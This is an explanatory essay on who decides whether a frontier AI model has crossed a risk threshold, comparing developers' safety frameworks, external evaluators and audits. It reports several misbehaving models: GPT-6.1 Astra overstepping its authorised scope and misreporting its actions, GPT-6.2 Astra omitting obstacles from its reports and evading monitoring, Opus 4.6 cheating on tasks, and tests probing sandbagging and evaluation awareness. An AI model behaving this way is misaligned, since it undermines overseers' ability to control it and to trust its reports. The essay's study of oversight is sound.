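# Who decides whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold: external evaluators' findings and the developer's authority

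## Who tests a frontier model and who decides what the results mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions in biology and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop such models. The abilities that make the models useful could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, so developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. They often let external evaluators, which are outside organisations that may be private or governmental, test it as well. The evaluators report their findings, and the developer decides what the findings mean and whether to release the model.

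Developers make these decisions under policies they write themselves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own title for the document (Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework).

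Most frameworks describe levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must have matching safeguards in place before going further. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, restricting who may use it, and protecting its weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

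OpenAI and Anthropic have used words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" in their risk thresholds. No test score is equivalent to these words, so the decision falls to whoever judges whether a model's score meets them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice would have had anyway, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. A model reaches the Critical level when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without a human. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it needs such safeguards for a Critical model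 even during development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

### From a test to a release

Five steps lie between the first measurement and a model in customers' hands.

1. Test. The developer's staff, and in some cases evaluators, measure what the model can do. They may set it question papers or hacking exercises, let experts probe it in conversation, or compare people who work with the model against people who work without it.
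2. Report. Whoever ran the test writes up the result. Evaluators send their reports to the developer, and some also publish them. The developer prints a selection of results in the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with a new model. The details of how testers reached those results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report of September 2026.
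3. Reading. Someone interprets the result: how strong it is, what the test may have missed, how far a classroom exercise resembles the real crime.
4. Threshold determination. The developer decides that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the company will treat it as if it had.
5. Release decision. The developer decides whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. The first users may be the company's own employees.

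Evaluators test and report, and they may offer a reading of their own. The determination and the release decision belong to the developer alone.

A test score does not automatically show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by staff at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a long-term ambition to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would lie above it. This is hard because a test reveals only as much ability as the testers manage to draw out of the model, and better prompts, extra software tools or additional training can bring out more. The institute's staff said they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. OpenAI likewise treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Two competent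 readers can therefore take the same modest score as a reassurance or as a warning, and the conclusion depends heavily on whether the developer must show that the model is below the threshold or somebody else must show that it is above.

OpenAI's Astra model passed through all five steps in 2026, and OpenAI selected the testers, judged the risk level and chose which model to release. While its staff were still assessing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" on testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, tested Astra before the public release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evidence had led it to believe that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards. It later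 held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It helps to keep the determination separate from the release decision, because a company can place a model at its highest level of danger and still sell it if it considers the safeguards good enough.

### Who decides inside the company

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached the actual threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert probing, laboratory studies or an assessment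 by evaluators. OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so the scores alone do not determine the outcome. If safeguards are necessary, the group assesses whether they suffice. OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's appendix on decision-making, which makes Leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation. Only the board can reverse Leadership's decisions, and no outside party has a share in that power.

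If OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model independently "when available and feasible". OpenAI judges whether both conditions are met. Its advisory group "may opt" to obtain an independent expert opinion, which it considers alongside other evidence. If that opinion is adverse, OpenAI's staff must present it to the group, but nobody has to accept it or reply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, similarly says that external experts inform the written justification for accepting a risk "as available and appropriate".

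These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was partly because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which the company had written when they were still hypothetical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November blog post, describes a safety review at each stage as a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the results for every covered model go to the group. But the post is not the framework itself, and the company may not have intended to change any roles.

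Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, gave "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Staff wrote capability and safeguards reports for them, and Anthropic undertook to seek input from outside experts while it developed and ran its assessments. Before a deployment went forward, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the decision, the underlying safeguards report and any external feedback. An evaluator's objection, if Anthropic had asked for it, would therefore have reached the trust as well as the two people who could overrule it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the objection could not have forced anything beyond that disclosure. The policy also provided for a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive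 outcomes", so reviewers could check whether Anthropic had followed its process but not whether it had interpreted a test correctly. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with a third one, which dropped the earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about governance. Version 2.0 named three bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In version 3.0, which METR lists as current in December 2025, the company replaced those names with "appropriate governance function". It describes outside input on its safeguards as optional and advisory. Version 3.0 does not make clear who would receive an adverse finding or what would follow from it.

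Amazon, by contrast, specifies who must be told. The team that runs the threshold evaluations must report any result above a threshold to senior leadership, and the report goes to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. When evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team applies safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon at 75% for its go/no-go protocol, the rules on when a model may proceed to deployment and who decides, and gave the same score to Anthropic, OpenAI and three others. But a clear protocol covers who inside the company must be told of a result, and does not help an evaluator who interprets that result differently from the company.

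### How the frameworks score

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, published in December 2025 and since revised, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores range from 0%, where the company does not mention the matter, to 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

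Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The authors note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their benchmark is based on industries with decades of practice.

Meta's framework scored highest on risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept, with 22%. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the others scored below 10%. The assessment's ideal is a statement of both severity and probability, which no company offers. OpenAI, for example, calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not state what chance of such harm it would accept. If an evaluator showed that a release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe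 harm, the framework would provide no limit for judging whether that was too much. The developer would decide at the moment of release, with a product waiting.

Stelling and colleagues also write that most frameworks do not make clear who has final decision or veto rights. Yet protocols for go/no-go decisions were the strongest element of decision-making they found, with ten of the twelve companies scoring 50% or more. The two findings are compatible because many frameworks identify an executive who approves a deployment, but very few identify anyone with the authority to refuse it. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having any function that can challenge management, and nine scored 10% or less for board-level oversight of risk. Naver, the South Korean internet company, is an exception, since its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision.

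One criterion bears directly on evaluators: whether the company promises to let them write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve scored 0%.

The study assesses documents, not conduct, so a company with careful habits and a thin framework would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. xAI had committed to sharing results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The median score of 18% is therefore a rough measure, and it depends on the weights and on a demanding benchmark. The zeros on suppression are more reliable because they depend only on whether a company had written a promise on the subject, and apparently none had.

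### What evaluators claim for themselves

Only a few organisations do the outside testing, and they are rather different. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete by itself. SecureBio focuses on biology. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who oversee it. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce are government bodies.

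Staff at the British institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. They described themselves as a "constructive partner" to developers, whose role is to check companies' claims, find weaknesses that developers can repair, and keep the government informed. They saw evaluations as a tool for "decision-makers", who must judge whether the safeguards suffice. This describes an adviser that cannot vouch for a model's safety and does not claim the authority to hold a model back. The institute has gained experience since then, so its view of the science may be out of date. Even if evaluators cannot reliably certify that a model is safe, one can still think that their finding of danger should carry some force.

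Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform rounds of testing and fixes before developers decide whether to release a model. In the same report, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, called evaluation results among the best evidence available about safety but said transparency was "quite poor overall right now". No common rules govern how evaluators work with developers or what their reports include, though several organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose their test conditions and conflicts of interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can do little more than choose which terms to accept.

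### The weight a finding can carry

The many kinds of outside testing can be ranked by what a finding obliges the developer to do. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. An evaluator gives the model twenty laboratory troubleshooting problems, and it solves fourteen, where trained biologists average eleven. The evaluator concludes that the model has probably reached the developer's threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon. The developer's staff disagree because they think the problems resemble published exercises in the model's training data.

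At the lowest level, the developer only has to seek the finding. It commissions the test, reads the memo and files it. It then releases the model on 1 March, and nobody outside the two organisations learns of the fourteen problems.

If somebody must publish the finding, the developer still releases the model on 1 March, but the public can see both the evaluator's result and the developer's statement that the model is below the threshold. Journalists, customers and legislators can then ask about the difference, though whether they do depends on how many of them read system cards.

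A finding creates more work for the developer if it requires a response. The developer's staff have to give written reasons before the release, so they must check which of the problems really resemble published exercises. If they find five, the explanation looks weak, because the model solved at least nine others, and an executive has to sign it or reconsider. The release may still happen on time, since the rule requires reasons but sets no standard for them.

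If an external evaluator's finding can cause a delay, the delay lasts for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, or until a board committee has considered the finding. Suppose the evaluator uses that time to write twenty new problems and repeat the test. On 31 March, the developer has better evidence but can still decide that the model is below the threshold.

At the highest level of authority, an external evaluator's finding can block a model's release until the developer adds the safeguards that the threshold requires, or until the evaluator or a public authority withdraws the finding. The developer's staff can no longer act on their theory about published exercises unless they persuade someone outside the company.

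A finding has formal standing when a contract or law gives it a defined right to an answer or to escalation, or the power to delay or block a release. Findings at the two lower levels have no formal standing. The order of the levels is not strict, since a government evaluator's finding about weapons might delay a release and never become public. A mistaken finding also does more harm when it carries more weight. If the developer's staff were right about the exercises, publishing the finding would have caused them some embarrassment, while blocking the release would have kept a harmless product off the market.

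Present arrangements rank low on this scale. OpenAI's clause does not quite reach the first rung, because the company decides whether outside testing is warranted. Publication depends on habit and goodwill, given the twelve zeros. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced one with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. This would let evaluators see more, but it does not yet give their findings weight in the developer's decision. A developer that reaches a higher rung through its own policy can also move back down. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it had rewritten the document and dropped the commitment.

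## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Frontier developers let outsiders test their models but want to decide for themselves what the results mean. The industry's fullest statement of this position is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, whose member firms develop frontier models. The report says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance. It gives assessors three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

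In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually choosing results that were surprising or close to a threshold. They may review a test's design, such as whether a hacking exercise measures attacking skill or only skill at puzzles. They may read the developer's whole argument, from test results to safety conclusion, and look for gaps. That review comes close to deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, because the assessors judge whether the reasoning behind a deployment decision is sound. The Frontier Model Forum does not say what should happen if they find it unsound and the developer disagrees.

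Robustness means testing a safety claim with a method that the assessor chooses. METR and Apollo Research bring their own tasks and techniques, and other testers attack the safeguards as a criminal might. If several methods give the same result, the developer can be more confident, and if one exposes a new risk, the developer may revise its plans. Supplementation is more like hiring extra staff. A developer without enough biologists brings some in to design a test for its own use, or takes on more testers in a busy month.

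In the example of the imagined model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, an assessor could confirm the result by rerunning the problems and asking whether they measure anything relevant to weapons. The assessor could also test the result's robustness by writing different problems, or supplement the developer's work by writing the original twenty at its request. Each would give the developer a better measurement, but its own staff would still decide whether the result reached the threshold, and an adverse finding could not force them to act.

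### What the developer knows and has to weigh

The Forum's main reason for this division is that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". They trained the model, tested its earlier versions and watched colleagues use it. An evaluator typically gets a version of the model, some documents and limited time. In the laboratory example, the dispute depended on whether the problems resembled exercises in the training data, and only the developer's staff can search that data.

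But the developer creates much of this gap itself. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights. This is reasonable, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. Still, a company that limits what evaluators see cannot rely heavily on their limited knowledge as a reason to keep the decision for itself. An embedded assessment would weaken this argument considerably.

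A better argument is that dangerous ability is only one factor in a release decision. According to the Forum, a developer whose model has crossed a threshold must still judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough, given who will use the model and what else is already available. An evaluator who measured only the ability has not assessed these other factors.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different release plans for two models from spring 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, GPT-5.5 was about as capable at such attacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly less. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.5 and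 relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. A rule that tied release to measured ability would have treated the two plans alike.

Outsiders can also test whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. The institute's experts found a single attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. So the argument shows that a capability score should not settle a release, but it gives less reason to think that only the developer can judge the other factors.

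### How much one test can bear

OpenAI has described the weaknesses of current testing in detail. Its guidance for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), asks them to state what claim a test supports. A test may show what a model can do when testers push it hard, how well safeguards resist an attack, or how two models compare under equal conditions. The result holds only for the set-up that produced it, including the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry.

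The way a test is set up can greatly change a model's score. When the AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report such a score as performance under that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

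Tests can also mislead when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, refuses the task, has seen the answers in training, faces a problem that nobody could solve, or deliberately does badly. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded the successes that came from exploiting the scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a framework had set its threshold at 10 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on which successes the reviewers counted.

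Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 is even harder to interpret. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows human intentions. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. The score is reassuring, but the model's suspicion is a good reason to treat it with caution.

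In its guidance, OpenAI defines an "evaluation" as a particular test and an "assessment" as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. It wants reports detailed enough for "decision makers" to understand what a result supports, but it does not name the decision makers or make any result binding. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

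These defects are a strong objection to letting one score automatically stop a release. They are a much weaker objection to giving someone outside the company a say, because the developer's own tests have them too. Many of the errors on OpenAI's list, including small budgets, poor harnesses, refusals and deliberate underperformance, make a model look less dangerous than it is. Because the science is immature, somebody has to exercise judgement over the results, but that is not a reason to leave it to the company selling the model.

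### Liability and access

Defenders of the developer's authority can also argue that the developer answers for the consequences, a point the Forum and OpenAI leave out of their guidance. If a model causes harm, the injured will sue the company that released it, and if an evaluator wrongly blocks a good product, the company loses the revenue. It seems fair that whoever pays for a mistake should make the decision. But liability comes after the harm, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. In a disaster on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

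The other argument is that evaluators might get less access if an adverse finding could stop a launch. They do their best work with material that developers share voluntarily, such as versions of a model with little safety training. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate steps. To protect its launch, a cautious company might offer a shorter test, a weaker version or nothing at all, and everyone would know less about the model. This prediction is reasonable when testing is voluntary, but much weaker if the law requires access.

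### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a developer can rule against its own interest is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (2026).

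OpenAI's internal tests led it to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers saw the model continue with tasks without asking permission, use external tools when that was unsafe and give inaccurate accounts of its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had improved in being less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that Jain spoke of a "trade-off" in such decisions. A model that gives up less easily is more useful, but it may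 also be more likely to push past a limit.

None of these accounts credits an outside finding. The AI Security Institute published an adverse report on the same day, but it concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The institute had tested that model in simulations before its release, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it went ahead after the testers had told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

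The comparison counts against the developer's side. Exceeding its authority was one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and an outside body found a version of the same fault in a model that OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the institute's alignment tests, so the company had at least some of the results by the release on 3 September. Those results could not have forced it to delay, and the judgement to go ahead was OpenAI's alone. It may have had good reasons, since the simulations ran without the safeguards that customers would face.

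Shelving the model still hurt OpenAI. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to hold its conference without the new model. That summer it had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs until 28 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. These sacrifices count against the idea that a developer will always find a reason to proceed.

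### The developer's interest in the answer

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that it should never have been OpenAI's to make. He writes that a company gains by having the best model on the market, and that even if OpenAI continues to behave sensibly, its competitors may not. He also doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

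The conflict of interest can bias even honest staff. Most test results near a threshold are ambiguous, and a company with a launch date has a reason to look harder for flaws in an alarming result than in a reassuring one. The staff who noticed that the laboratory problems resembled published exercises might have been right, but they might not have searched the training data as carefully if the model had solved only eight. Outsiders cannot easily check for this bias, because a company that explains away a warning leaves little public trace, whereas a cancelled launch makes headlines.

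Competition increases the pressure, because the more cautious company loses time to the less cautious one and can always lower its own bar. OpenAI had set Jain's "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra and could have moved it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

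OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists this among OpenAI's own headline findings, along with the model's greater success at evading monitoring in some tests. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on that shelved model, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead. But OpenAI saw a decline in a related area and this time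 judged it acceptable, so its refusal in September showed that it was willing to stop once but did not commit it to doing so again.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that companies also lose money when they release bad models, and that customers will leave a developer whose product misleads them. That is true, and it probably helped in September, because a model that misreports its work annoys the person who pays for it. The incentive is weaker when the people harmed are not customers who can leave. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen may please its user while endangering strangers.

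To guard against biased readings, the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to look for companies that use favourable data selectively, dismiss contrary findings or treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. It also allows for assessors inside the company who are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check. These checks could catch much wishful thinking, though the company still chooses whether to act on the findings. Giving the decision to outside evaluators would not remove bias, because they have limits and interests of their own.

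The Forum's position may also be provisional. It describes outside assessment as a "relatively nascent" field with few qualified organisations and no technical standards, and it calls for accreditation, shared methods and stable funding. It expects that robust outside assessment may become more important as models grow more capable, but it does not say whether an accredited assessor using agreed methods should then be able to overrule a developer.

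## The case for independent review of the developer's reading

A developer can keep the final decision and still let outsiders check its reasoning. Supporters of this middle view want reviewers to see the developer's evidence, examine how it got from test results to a conclusion about the threshold, and publish their opinion, including any disagreement. The public would then know if the developer overruled them.

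Reviewing a developer's determination is different from testing its model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used its own method to estimate how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio ran its own test of the model's practical virology skills. OpenAI asked outsiders to judge its own method for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download and alter.

To find out whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI's staff tried to do it themselves and measured the result. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing power to repeat such an experiment. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its method and records of the test runs with reviewers, who sent back recommendations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed the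 retraining process in response. The gpt-oss paper and system card list the recommendations OpenAI adopted and explain why it rejected the others. OpenAI gave this written answer voluntarily, whereas a reviewer with formal standing would have a right to one. An adverse review could not have stopped OpenAI from publishing the weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

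*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for making such reviews routine. Under the plan, private auditors, some commercial and some nonprofit, would verify developers' safety and security claims. They would also judge each developer's practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

An audit would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. A model can do harm without reaching a customer, for example if a thief copies its weights, so a good test result for the released product does not rule out such harm. Auditors would examine training processes and governance records and interview staff. In the example of the twenty laboratory problems, an auditor could ask to see the developer's search of its training data for similar exercises and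 read the records of the meeting at which executives dismissed the score.

The paper grades audits by depth on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At Level 4, they could rule out any important deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. It considers Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so a company that set out to mislead its auditors might still succeed.

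The authors argue against companies "grading their own homework," partly because self-assessment has a mixed record in other industries. They also argue that greater openness would not be enough. Many details that matter for safety are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, and someone reading a system card cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who let outsiders see non-public information have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The authors do not want to rely entirely on governments either, since governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the work.

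Brundage and colleagues propose eight design principles, none of which gives an auditor power over a release. Boards and executives would receive the full report, as would a regulator in some cases, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The developer could correct factual errors, but the auditors would control the conclusions. An adverse opinion would not directly force the developer to act, but Brundage and colleagues hope financial pressure will. They want governments to build audits into their purchasing rules and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A company with a bad audit might then lose contracts.

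### What METR accepted and disputed at Anthropic

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the reasoning behind it.

The first two assessments dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses in code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR accepted the conclusion but replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing down anything that would give it away, though METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model.

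Anthropic revised its report while METR was working on the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. These counts are only a rough measure of the review's influence, because METR also added some new issues during the review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected more strongly to Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although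 METR did not consider the comparison rigorous. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report on 3 March. The revision led METR to drop 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. For example, Anthropic had originally argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and METR had pointed out that they could also arise in other stages. METR at first "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and it dropped the "mostly" after the revision. Its two main objections remained. Anthropic could clarify its argument within a week, but answering those objections would have required new experiments.

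METR's third review returned to what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

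Three of the 16 employees initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

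The survey had other flaws. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic had also labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR further objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI progress could still accelerate dangerously if models did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

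METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer working before the release would not have had the evidence from public use. The model was already on sale, so METR's criticism could not have forced Anthropic to do anything, but METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey.

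### Who decides whether a review happens

Anthropic had a general veto over the publication of METR's two 2026 reviews, and METR hopes to end that arrangement. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR submitted both reviews to the company before publication, mainly so that Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR was free to indicate any removals. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review, and Anthropic removed nothing from the other. Anthropic let METR publish strong criticism, so the veto may have mattered little here, but a less tolerant company could use the same right to keep a disagreement from the public.

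OpenAI's contracts give it a similar power. Testers must submit publications for written approval, and OpenAI treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidential information and check facts, and that payment never depends on a result.

Anthropic made some external review compulsory in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now publishes Risk Reports, in which it describes its models' abilities and its safeguards, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The second condition makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes in full. Reviewers can also check whether the redactions are justified.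 METR found the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report broadly reasonable. In its risk report on a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were reasonable.

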